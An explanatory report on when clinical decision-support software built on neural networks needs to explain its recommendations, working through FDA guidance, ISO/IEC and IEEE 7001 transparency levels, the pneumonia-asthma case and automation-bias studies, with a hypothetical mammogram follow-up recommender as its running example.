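# Explanation requirements for clinical decision-support systems built on deep learning

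## Why clinicians cannot read a deep-learning recommender's reasoning

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. It includes drug-interaction warnings, screening reminders, standard sets of orders for a condition, and lists of possible diagnoses or treatments. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates computer-based versions to the 1970s. Many now run inside the electronic health record. Traditionally, the software compares facts about the patient with a store of medical knowledge, presents an assessment or suggestion, and leaves the decision to the clinician.

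A deep-learning recommender is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from past patients' records. It outputs a risk, a diagnosis or a ranked list of options for a clinician to consider. A clinician who sees the list cannot tell from the network why one option came first.

That gap matters because clinicians have to answer for what they do with the advice. An international technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists justifying their own actions to other people among the aims of AI users. One of its examples is a doctor considering whether to overrule an automated diagnosis that looks atypical.

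### Written rules and learned weights

Sutton and colleagues divide clinical decision-support systems into knowledge-based systems, which apply written rules, and non-knowledge-based systems, which apply patterns extracted from data by machine learning or statistics. Both kinds have a base, an inference engine that applies the base's content to the patient's details, and a communication mechanism, such as a panel in the health record, that shows the clinician the result. The relevant difference is in the base, which holds rules in a knowledge-based system and a model in a non-knowledge-based one.

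*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on which of these products it regulates as medical devices, gives the example of a simple rule that flags a low potassium level when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. The rule would read: IF the new order is digoxin AND the latest potassium result is below the laboratory's range, THEN warn. The doctor can retrace every step by looking at the order, the result and the range. If the blood sample predates a course of potassium supplements, the doctor can see that the warning uses an old value and discount it.

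Larger systems chain many such rules, often as a decision tree. *The Application of Knowledge-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of decision support for chronic disease, found that rules and trees were the most common ways to turn clinical protocols into software, and noted that people can easily understand each branch of a tree.

Readable rules still fail, but people can trace the failure to a written condition and check it. Sutton and colleagues describe a system that prompted vaccination for patients who had lost their spleen, which raises the risk of infection. The trigger was an entry on the patient's problem list, but 71% of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy" had no such entry. The hospital therefore added a second tool to improve the problem lists.

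Most clinical decision-support systems are still rule-based, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), and they are only as good as the expert knowledge behind them. Learned systems depend instead on the quality, completeness and relevance of their data.

A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units. One unit in the first layer computes:

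h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the patient's details as numbers, such as her age, or 1 for a family history of breast cancer and 0 for none. Each w is a weight, b is a constant, and f is a simple function, for example one that turns negative totals into zero. The result h becomes an input to the units of the next layer, and this repeats until the last layer produces a score for each option.

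Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. It starts from more or less arbitrary values, runs a past case through the network, compares the output with the known answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A procedure called backpropagation passes the error back through the layers. After many passes over many cases, the outputs fit the past answers well, but the procedure never requires a weight to correspond to anything a doctor would recognise.

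### A recommender for follow-up after a mammogram

The discussion below uses another example from the FDA's guidance, software that analyses information in a patient's medical record, including the findings in her latest mammography report, and gives the clinician a list of follow-up options after her annual mammogram. It takes in the radiologist's report but not the image. The developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and summarises its performance using the rates of cancer later detected with supplemental imaging and biopsy.

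The labelling identifies the software's purpose, outputs, and intended clinicians and patients. The decision is not urgent, and the clinician should have the time and training to assess the supporting studies. But the clinician lacks an adequate account of which information the software uses, how the training cases are distributed across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, and which variables influenced the recommendation. For these reasons, the FDA classes the software as a device.

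The guidance does not specify the type of algorithm. This report assumes it is a deep neural network, but a simpler statistical model could fit the same description. By contrast, a developer could probably write another of the FDA's breast-screening examples as a short set of rules. That product uses family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status (whether the patient carries a gene variant that raises the risk of breast cancer) to recommend that the clinician consider more frequent mammograms or an additional ultrasound.

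A hypothetical patient is 47, and her mother had breast cancer at 44. Her imaging report notes dense breast tissue and a benign finding, category 2 on the standard BI-RADS scale for breast imaging. The recommender ranks supplemental ultrasound first and a return to annual mammograms second, the reverse of what her doctor had expected.

### Why the weights are not reasons

Even if the developer published every weight, a doctor could not follow the network's reasoning. A hypothetical network with 500 inputs and two layers of 1,000 units has 500,000 weights between the inputs and the first layer, and 1,000,000 between the two layers. A doctor who did one multiplication a second, day and night, would need more than 17 days to work through one patient, and she would learn only that ultrasound comes first, which the screen already showed. ISO/IEC uses the word simulatability for people's ability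 to apply a system's criteria in their heads and arrive at its output, which they can do with the digoxin rule but not with the network.

A single weight has no clinical meaning, which is a larger obstacle than the amount of arithmetic, since a computer can do the arithmetic in an instant. The effect of the weight connecting "dense tissue" to one unit of the first layer depends on the other 499 inputs to that unit and on what the later layers do with the result. The influence of breast density on the recommendation is therefore spread over many weights and can differ between patients.

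ISO/IEC distinguishes having access to a model from understanding it. A model is intrinsically interpretable when people can understand its criteria and decision process from its structure or content, and a model with millions of parameters usually does not qualify. This distinction was harder to settle in drafting a transparency standard for the professional body IEEE. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) lists among the difficulties whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts and still not understand the behaviour that emerges from them. Such an inspection is of little use to a doctor who has to advise a patient.

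A model's weights reflect whatever helped to predict the answers in the training cases, whether or not it has anything to do with medicine. This would remain a problem even if somebody could translate the weights into words. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe a model that researchers at Mount Sinai hospital built to separate high-risk from other patients on X-ray images. It did very well there and much worse elsewhere, because it had picked up traces of the X-ray machine that the hospital used exclusively for high-risk intensive-care patients. No weight would have been labelled as referring to the machine. Amann and colleagues argue that methods which identify the inputs behind a prediction can expose such faults before a product reaches clinical validation.

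### An expert in medicine, a layperson about the model

A breast radiologist knows what dense tissue can hide on a mammogram and when a benign finding deserves a second look, but this knowledge doesn't help her interpret the output of a unit in a network's second layer. Amann and colleagues group doctors with patients as end users without technical training, who need simpler explanations than developers do. Winfield and colleagues also count end users among the non-experts, in a standard whose scope includes medical diagnosis systems. They define explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making.

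Developers and clinicians also use explanations differently. An account of the network's inner workings is useful to developers because they can change the network, but ISO/IEC notes that the same account can be incomprehensible to end users. A clinician, who cannot change the network, has to decide whether to follow its recommendation for a particular patient.

The clinician can use her expertise once the explanation is in clinical terms. If she learns that the software ranked ultrasound first because of the patient's dense tissue and mother's cancer, she can check both against the record. She may also know something missing from the software's data, such as an ultrasound the patient had at another hospital last month. The FDA recommends that software base its recommendations on information whose meaning the intended clinician can be expected to understand independently.

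### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation gives the reasons for one particular output. For the invented patient, it might be that dense tissue and her mother's early cancer were the main reasons the system ranked ultrasound first. A global explanation describes how the system works in general and how well it performs, such as a ranking of the inputs that matter most across all patients, together with the cancer detection rates. ISO/IEC defines the two words similarly, but its "global" covers only how a model arrives at its predictions, not how good they are.

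Doctors already rely on tests that they understand only globally. Amann and colleagues point out that doctors know which biochemical reactions lead to a laboratory result but cannot explain the result of an individual test. For a recommender, an explanation of the individual result will often be available too.

With a neural network, that account is usually a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. In the mammogram case, the method might remove the mother's cancer from the record, run the network again, and find that the score for ultrasound drops from 0.70 to 0.45 (invented figures). It would then list family history as a strong reason. That reason comes from an experiment on the network, not from the network itself, and a different experiment might give a different answer.

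Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. If an explanation of the Mount Sinai model's prediction had pointed to shadows on the patient's lungs, it would have sounded sensible to doctors but been unfaithful, because the prediction came from traces of the machine that took the image.

ISO/IEC distinguishes a rationale for a decision, which identifies causes that affected it, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision and assumes nothing about what affected it. Under the specification, both can be used in explanations, and an explanation for end users can put comprehension ahead of faithfulness. This is risky in medicine because clinicians want explanations partly to catch the system's mistakes, and a justification that would support the output whatever had produced it cannot help them do so. Clinicians also cannot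 reliably detect an unfaithful reason from their medical knowledge, since it can make perfect clinical sense.

### Over-reliance on the recommendation

Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated suggestion. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. In the running case, she might order an unnecessary ultrasound, or fail to consider a biopsy because it was not on the list.

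Wrong advice from an AI can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the suggestions came from a simulated system, the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, at a 30% error rate, and not how often a product in use would mislead them.

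A smaller study is more consistent with experience protecting readers from AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. The contrast with the mammogram experiment may be due to chance, given so few readings, or to the different tasks, but both experiments give reason to worry that AI errors will mislead junior staff.

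### What a clinician might ask for

A doctor who receives a suggestion without reasons can check it only by redoing the whole judgement herself. To avoid this, she might first ask the system to give a short reason with its list of suggestions, such as the two or three facts that led it to rank ultrasound first.

The doctor might also want to ask for more explanation when the short reason surprises her or the patient has questions. Winfield and colleagues describe a care robot that could answer "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, what it would do in some other situation. As a question of the second kind, the doctor might ask whether ultrasound would still come first if the mother had been 70 at her diagnosis.

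Finally, she might ask to see the 100,000 training cases that the weights come from. She could reasonably want to know how many of the women in them resembled this patient, what follow-up they had, and whether it found cancer. But each case is another patient's medical record, and an unusual combination of age, diagnosis and clinic can identify a woman even without her name. Summaries and explanations based on the records carry some of the same risk, because an attacker can sometimes use them to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

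## Deciding whether to require explanation or rely on validation

Explanations cost money to build and check, and some of them put patients' privacy at risk. A hospital could instead rely on validation, which measures how well the recommender performs on patients whose outcomes are already known. Internal validation uses cases that the developer held back from training, and external validation uses cases from other hospitals.

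Ethicists disagree about whether validation is enough. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviewed 44 papers on the question. Seventeen argued that a system must be explainable to be ethically acceptable in healthcare. The other 27 rejected a general requirement, although 10 of these made the need for explanation depend on circumstances such as the risk to the patient. All 44 are philosophical discussions, so the count reflects opinion rather than effects on patients.

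### The duty to justify a decision

Amann and colleagues defend explanation on medical, legal and ethical grounds. Much of their case rests on the argument that a doctor must be able to justify her decisions to her patient, and to a court if something goes wrong. They argue that she cannot justify a decision that depends on a recommendation she cannot explain, so she should not use opaque recommenders for critical decisions. They also warn that doctors might follow an opaque system dogmatically, because departing from its advice could expose them to blame.

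*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of 34 publications, answers this argument by considering two situations in which a doctor receives a treatment recommendation. If she has other information about the patient, she can use it to justify her decision, whether or not the software provides an explanation. If she has none, she could not assess an explanation anyway and would be relying on the software's track record.

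The dilemma is incomplete because a doctor can check the software's facts even if she could not have produced its ranking. Suppose the software lists a patient's mother's breast cancer at 44 as a main reason for ultrasound, and the patient says her stepmother had the cancer, not her mother. The doctor now knows that the recommendation rests partly on a mistake, even if she has no view of her own about ultrasound.

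Informed consent is a weaker reason to require an explanation with every output. Amann and colleagues argue that patients need to understand the basis of the advice they receive, but say that doctors should be able to explain, at a minimum, what the system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A hospital can write this global explanation once and use it for every patient.

The same is largely true of patients' values. Amann and colleagues note that a system designed to maximise survival may not suit a patient who cares more about reducing suffering. If a developer trained the mammogram recommender to find as many cancers as possible, it may recommend more imaging than a woman would want after a distressing false alarm. She needs to know which outcome the developer chose, and she could not learn this from a list of the facts behind her own ranking. Ploug and Holm (2025),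 in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue more broadly that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

### The pneumonia model that scored asthma as low risk

The best-known case for looking inside a model comes from a large project in the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project in detail.

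Neural networks were the most accurate models. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up one weighted term for each input. On another, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

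The project also tested a method that learns written rules. It was less accurate, but people could read what it had learned, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. But a model that scored them as low risk could have led a hospital to send them home instead of giving them that care.

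The researchers inferred that the neural networks had also learned this pattern, but did not observe it in them directly. They could have repaired the fault by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody had thought to look for. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project therefore used logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing a single weight.

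Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death, which the original project's researchers had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

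Internal validation would not have exposed the asthma fault. The asthmatic patients in the held-back cases had received the same intensive care, so the model would have predicted their survival well. External validation would also have missed the fault if other hospitals treated such patients the same way. The prediction was accurate for patients under existing care and became dangerous only if used to justify withholding that care. A clinical trial might have revealed this, but by exposing patients to harm. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) considers a model with an AUC of 0.95 on data from a million patients, and insists that a human expert must still be able to understand and edit it before anyone uses it.

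A similar fault could arise in the mammogram recommender. Suppose doctors at the 10 training sites sent most women with a strong family history straight for an MRI. The MRI would find many of their cancers, leaving few for a later ultrasound to detect. The network could then learn that ultrasound is less useful for women with a strong family history, including those who never had an MRI.

The researchers in this case discovered the fault by reading a rule about patients in general, before any doctor had used a model. This is a good reason to give developers and assessors a global account of what a system has learned. It gives less direct support to showing doctors a reason beside each output, although a doctor who read that asthma had lowered her patient's predicted risk might well have objected.

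### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, takes a stricter position in a 2019 paper that Amann and colleagues discuss. She argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation only approximates a black-box model, so it can misdescribe how the model works, while people can read an interpretable model's actual criteria. Rudin also attributes the supposed loss of accuracy with interpretable models to poor modelling.

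Amann and colleagues accept that built-in explanations are generally more accurate than post-hoc approximations. But they doubt that models with built-in explanations always perform as well as neural networks, which may do better in some applications, and they think some post-hoc methods are still useful.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* offers a mathematical reply to Rudin. Let A be the set of all models that could do a task, and E the explainable models among them. Since every model in E is also in A:

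best performance in E ≤ best performance in A

Restricting the choice to explainable models can never improve on the best possible performance, and it may reduce it. But the best explainable model can perform as well as the best model overall, so this does not show that requiring explainability reduces performance in a particular case. The comparison is also between the best models that could exist, whereas a developer with limited data has to choose from the models she can find.

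The results in Caruana and colleagues' paper support Rudin's argument. On the pneumonia data, their readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, its AUC was 0.783, compared with 0.784 for the better opaque method. But the comparison did not include a neural network, and both tasks used entries from patients' records rather than raw images. The mammogram recommender also works from the record, so a readable model is a plausible alternative to it, but these results are a poor guide for software that analyses the mammogram itself.

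Readability also has limits. The model for hospital readmission contained more than 4,000 terms, too many for an expert to examine carefully. Caruana and colleagues therefore sorted the terms by their effect on an individual patient's risk, and found that often fewer than 100 were relevant to that patient.

A buyer can decide without settling the general dispute by asking the developer to train an interpretable model on the same cases as the neural network and report both models' results on the same patients, none of them used in training. If the models perform about equally well, there is little reason to accept the neural network. If the neural network finds clearly more cancers with no more false alarms, insisting on the interpretable model would mean missing more cancers.

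### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The main argument for relying on validation is that doctors are right to use treatments that have proved effective even when nobody knows how they work, and the same applies to a recommender that has proved accurate. Requiring an explanation for the recommender but not for the treatment would be a double standard. Freyer and colleagues call this the double standard argument and trace it to the philosopher Alex John London in 2019.

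Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without fully understanding how it works. Plausible explanations, meanwhile, have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that less extensive surgery was as effective.

The 2025 review extends the argument to diagnosis. Doctors diagnose some conditions as idiopathic, meaning the cause is unknown, and others by exclusion, after ruling out the alternatives. The review cites estimates that as many as two in three patients have some symptom for which doctors give no biological cause. It also compares opaque AI with clinical practice guidelines, in which about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors weigh these recommendations against everything else they know about a patient, and the review argues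 that they can treat an opaque system's output the same way.

These comparisons show that a doctor can act responsibly without knowing a biological mechanism, but she usually knows why she chose the treatment for this patient. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but she can explain that her patient has bipolar disorder and that lithium helped similar patients in trials. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the conditions she ruled out. A guideline specifies which patients a recommendation is for, so a doctor can see when hers is not one of them. An opaque recommender doesn't show how its advice relates to the patient, and the double standard argument does not show that doctors can do without this information.

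Defenders of opaque systems can answer that experienced doctors also act on hunches, and that the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones. Freyer and colleagues report the counter-argument that clinicians can at least give some useful information about how they reached a decision. They suggest research comparing how opaque clinicians and AI systems are, which might resolve part of the disagreement.

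They also report the objection that evidence for an AI system's performance is more likely than evidence for a drug to be confounded, meaning that some unmeasured factor accounts for the result, as in the asthma pattern. A drug also has the same composition in every hospital, whereas a recommender's accuracy can depend on local equipment, record-keeping and treatment habits. Anyone who relies on the comparison with drugs should therefore expect evidence of similar quality, including trials of the recommender in use. Cancer detection rates from past cases, like those in the mammogram example, do not meet that standard on their own.

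### False reassurance about single cases

Even if good explanations would help doctors, requiring explanations might produce only bad ones. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) describe ways in which current techniques fail and can mislead doctors making decisions about individual patients. Without suitable explanation methods, they recommend rigorous internal and external validation, and they caution against requiring explainability for AI in clinical use.

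Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, argue that post-hoc explanations give users "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the system better. According to some of the papers that Freyer and colleagues reviewed, this could make automation bias worse.

The flaws in post-hoc methods can also support Rudin's conclusion. Freyer and colleagues found three papers whose authors infer from these flaws that healthcare should use only models that are explainable by design. Ghassemi and colleagues' recommendation depends on the quality of the available explanation methods, so a method that proved faithful and useful for individual patients would weaken their case.

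Validation shows how often a system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Amann and colleagues argue that an explanation can help doctors spot errors in individual cases, mainly systematic ones, such as those that affect patients unlike the ones in the training data. Random errors are much harder to identify, and will probably go unnoticed when the doctor agrees with the output. The 2025 review also cites evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, so explanations may not enable them to do it.

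Validation is better at exposing some other faults. The Mount Sinai X-ray model performed worse when researchers tested it elsewhere, which showed that it had a fault before anyone knew the cause. Separate results for each group of patients can show that a recommender does worse for women with dense breasts. A doctor can also compare her patient with the patients in the training data if the developer describes them. This comparison requires transparency about how the developer built and tested the system, which the FDA found lacking in the mammogram example. It does not require an explanation of each output.

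### Reliability as a reason for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that opacity is less of an obstacle to knowledge than many scholars believe. According to their view, called computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable enough process, whether or not she can see how the process works. She is therefore justified in trusting a recommender's output if validation and other evidence show that the recommender is reliable.

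This argument holds only if the reliability figure is for the group the patient belongs to. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of women have dense breasts, and that the recommender is right for 81% of them, 96% of the other women, and 90% of women overall. The patient in the running example has dense tissue, so her doctor should use the 81% figure. A hospital that relies on validation needs results for every group in which performance might differ, with enough patients in each to make the figures meaningful.

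Reliability may also not be enough for trust, which Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, identify as one of the most prominent worries among their commentators. A patient can accept that a recommendation is probably right and still want to know whether it reflects what matters to her.

The objection is stronger when a system helps allocate scarce care. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability in such cases. If a hospital has too few MRI appointments and the software places a patient low on the waiting list, she needs to know why before she can contest the decision, and the system's overall accuracy doesn't explain her place on the list.

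The 2025 review rejects a general requirement for explanation, but it accepts that fairness and European fundamental rights are reasons not to let opaque systems make decisions on their own. It makes an exception for systems that advise a clinician, who can give reasons for the final decision. That exception holds only if the clinician actually makes the decision. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so a clinician's presence does not guarantee independent judgement.

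### Naming the decision that an explanation should change

The arguments on both sides are more convincing for some uses than for others. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* argues that explanations should be judged by the tool and the setting, because the type and amount that are useful can vary considerably. Freyer and colleagues describe an argument that better access to care may justify accepting less explanation in regions with few specialists.

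Explanations also serve different purposes. *To explain or not to explain?* lists several, including finding flaws, judging whether to trust an output, talking to patients, checking for fairness and learning something new from the data.

Before requiring an explanation, a hospital can therefore identify the decision that the explanation should change and then ask whether validation evidence would support that decision equally well. The table applies this test to the main purposes of explanation.

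| Purpose | Decision it should change | Would validation serve as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Find faults in what the system learned | Whether to release or buy it | Only partly. External validation can expose reliance on one hospital's equipment, but can miss a fault like the asthma pattern. |
| Check one recommendation | Whether to follow it for this patient | Not if the worry is a wrong or missing fact. It serves better if the question is how often the advice is right for similar patients. |
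| Check for unfairness | Whether to restrict or retrain the system | Largely. Results for each group reveal a difference in performance, though an explanation may help to find the cause. |
| Help a patient choose | Which option she prefers | Largely. She mainly needs the benefits and harms of each option. |
| Let a patient contest a refusal | Whether to reverse it | No. She needs the reasons in her own case. |
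| Learn something about the disease | Which hypothesis to study next | No, but this is research and not a reason to require explanations in routine care. |

The 47-year-old patient's doctor had expected to recommend a return to annual mammograms and must now decide whether to order an ultrasound. Validation results for women with dense breasts would help the doctor decide how much weight to give the software's advice, but they would not reveal that it had counted a stepmother's cancer as a mother's. A short, faithful list of the main reasons for the advice could reveal that error, which justifies requiring one. Requiring a printout of the network's internal calculations is not justified, because the doctor could not use it to decide about the ultrasound.

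## Choosing the level of explanation

A contract that requires only that a recommender be "explainable" gives a hospital little protection, because the developer could claim that a user manual is enough. The hospital needs to specify which explanations its clinicians must be able to get. IEEE 7001, the *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, provides a scale for doing this. The standard is free (IEEE, 2022), and Winfield and colleagues described its draft, P7001.

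The standard covers autonomous systems with varying degrees of human oversight, including recommenders that leave the decision to a doctor. IEEE lists medical diagnosis recommenders among its examples. The standard also covers the data sets that developers use to train such systems.

### The scale for users

The standard defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular group of people. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the people who receive it. The scale for users runs from level 0 to level 5. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes the wording of each level, and *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) gives a plainer summary. The table draws on both and adds hypothetical examples for the mammogram recommender.

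| Level | What the user can obtain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | A ranked list of options with no account of how the software works |
| 1 | General information on how the system works, including the data used | A guide that lists the inputs, describes the 100,000 training cases and works through some typical patients |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | A training exercise in which a doctor changes an imaginary patient's details and sees how the ranking responds |
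| 3 | A brief, immediate answer to "why?" | "Ultrasound ranks first mainly because of dense tissue and the mother's cancer at 44." |
| 4 | A brief, immediate answer to "what if?" | "If the mother had been 70 at diagnosis, annual mammograms would rank first." |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Reasons that update as the doctor edits the record, with more detail for a doctor who is new to the software |

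Levels 2 and 4 can look alike because the doctor changes a patient's details in both. Level 2 is training material she might use once before starting work with the software, while level 4 lets her ask about a real patient during an appointment.

For most groups of people, each level of the standard includes the levels below it. Winfield and colleagues explain that the levels for users are an exception, so a developer may provide level 2's interactive material instead of level 1's manual. A hospital that asked only for level 4 could end up buying software that predicts what would happen if the mother had been 70, but gives no reason for the actual recommendation and no description of the training data, so the contract has to name every level the hospital wants.

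A higher level is also not always harder to provide. The standard describes each successive level as typically more challenging, but more of the designers surveyed by Schor and colleagues rated level 2 difficult (16 of 32) than level 3 (11 of 31) or level 4 (12 of 31). Most did rate level 5 difficult (26 of 32), as the standard suggests. A hospital should not assume that a product with a "what if?" function also comes with good training material.

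### Clinicians and the other groups

The standard sets separate levels for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winikoff and colleagues report that clinicians are the end users in its medical diagnosis example. The standard defines non-expert users as people who "have only a brief interaction or who interact every day" with a system, as quoted by Schor and colleagues. Because that definition is based on contact with the system rather than education, a breast radiologist can count as a non-expert user.

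A clinician's training affects what counts as an explanation, because the information has to be meaningful to the person reading it. A radiologist understands "BI-RADS category 2", but a family doctor might prefer "a benign finding". A specification should therefore name the kind of clinician as well as the level of explanation.

A system's level for one group is independent of its level for another. A recommender might explain its recommendations very well to doctors but keep no record of those explanations. Suppose it ranks annual mammograms first for a woman who turns out to have cancer. Investigators would need to know what information the software had and what it displayed that day, and they might be unable to reconstruct this if the developer has since retrained the network. The levels for investigators therefore concern recording, and level 4 requires a log of the reasons for the system's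 high-level decisions. For safety certifiers, Winfield and colleagues' requirements at higher levels include details of the training data's composition and provenance.

One person can belong to several groups. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people adopted the viewpoints of different roles at different times. A doctor who uses the recommender may later sit on the committee that reviews a missed cancer, and she will then need the log. It makes sense for the hospital to grant access by task rather than by job title.

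### Specification before design, assessment afterwards

The standard has two procedures. A buyer or developer writes a System Transparency Specification before or during design to set the levels a system must reach for each group. A System Transparency Assessment records the levels an existing system reaches, with the evidence for each. A hospital commissioning a recommender would write a specification, while one choosing between finished products would ask each supplier for an assessment. Under either procedure, a system meets a level if it demonstrably has the required property.

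A supplier's claim to comply with IEEE 7001 means very little by itself. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so the mammogram recommender could comply because it has a user manual, without ever giving a reason for a recommendation. Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare statement of compliance misleading. A buyer should ask which level the system reaches for each group.

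To choose the levels, they recommend an ethical risk assessment, which identifies how a system could harm people. They illustrate this with a fictional company that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes. The company visits healthcare facilities, drafts a transparency specification, then a product specification, assesses the risks, and repeats the process until the product is feasible and addresses both the risks and the transparency needs. It requires levels 1 and 2 for users. It rejects levels 3 and 4 because the robot has few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds.

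Recording why a level was left out is good practice, because readers can then check whether the reason applies to another product. This reason does not apply to the mammogram recommender, whose ranking depends on many facts about each patient. If the risk assessment lists an incorrect family history as a hazard, such as one that includes the stepmother's cancer, level 3 is an obvious response.

Adding levels of explanation can also create risks. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which explanation tools led to over-confidence in a model, and suggest that this may contribute to automation bias. A hospital's risk assessment should therefore consider that a doctor may accept a bad recommendation because it came with a plausible reason.

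### The standard's medical examples

An appendix to P7001 applies the scale to a medical diagnosis system. Winikoff and colleagues report that in this example clinicians need levels 1 to 4, which cover interactive information on how the system functions and the ability to ask "why?" and "what if?". The continuous explanation of level 5 is not required. The mammogram recommender is similar enough to this system that levels 1 to 4 are a sensible starting point.

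In a separate example on medical decision support, Winfield and colleagues describe a privacy check in which someone verifies that the system encrypts patient information in storage and in transit, and that only a defined list of providers can see it.

That check protects records from outsiders, but an explanation can reveal information to people on the list. A recommender's explanation for suggesting ultrasound might describe a similar woman from the training data in enough detail for a doctor at the same hospital to recognise her, even if the encryption worked perfectly. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between transparency and privacy in another of their examples, a robot toy whose explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

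IEEE intends the standard as an "umbrella" under which others can develop more detailed standards for particular fields, including healthcare. Until a hospital has such a standard, it has to work out the clinical details itself.

### What the levels leave open

The main gap that Winikoff and colleagues identify in the medical diagnosis example is faithfulness, which they call veracity. The standard's definition of transparency requires honest information, but the example does not cover how the system derives its explanations or how anyone can know that they match the actual reasons. A developer could provide a "why?" button, and a buyer could confirm that it works, without either checking whether the answers are true.

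Winikoff and colleagues propose a scoresheet that covers explainability in more detail. It records whether explanations are reliable, what the developer has done to make them so, how the system works, how well it works, and which kinds of question it can answer. It also records whether the source code and training data are available, and whether the buyer can talk to the developers and to trusted experts in the field.

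They also suggest testing faithfulness by looking for two situations in which the system behaves differently but gives reasons that are true of both. Suppose two women both have dense tissue and a mother who had breast cancer at 44. The recommender ranks ultrasound first for one woman and annual mammograms first for the other, citing only those two facts each time. The shared facts cannot account for the difference, so at least one explanation has left out something that mattered.

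Two of the six systems assessed with the scoresheet show why this matters. ChatGPT, which was asked to recommend activities for visitors to a city, answered many kinds of question about its suggestions, but no information was found on whether its answers reflected the real reasons for them. The other system generates artificial PET scans, a type of medical image. It came with information on how it worked and how well it performed, but it could not explain an individual image beyond giving a confidence level such as 0.85. A buyer who only counted the kinds of explanation on offer would prefer ChatGPT, despite having no grounds for believing its explanations.

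The medical diagnosis example also does not require explanations to indicate confidence or scope. Confidence matters when a reason rests on an uncertain fact, such as a family history that the patient half remembers. Scope is the range of circumstances in which an explanation holds. "Dense tissue was the main reason" might be true for this patient only while she is under 50, and a doctor who does not know this could wrongly apply the same reasoning to a 62-year-old patient.

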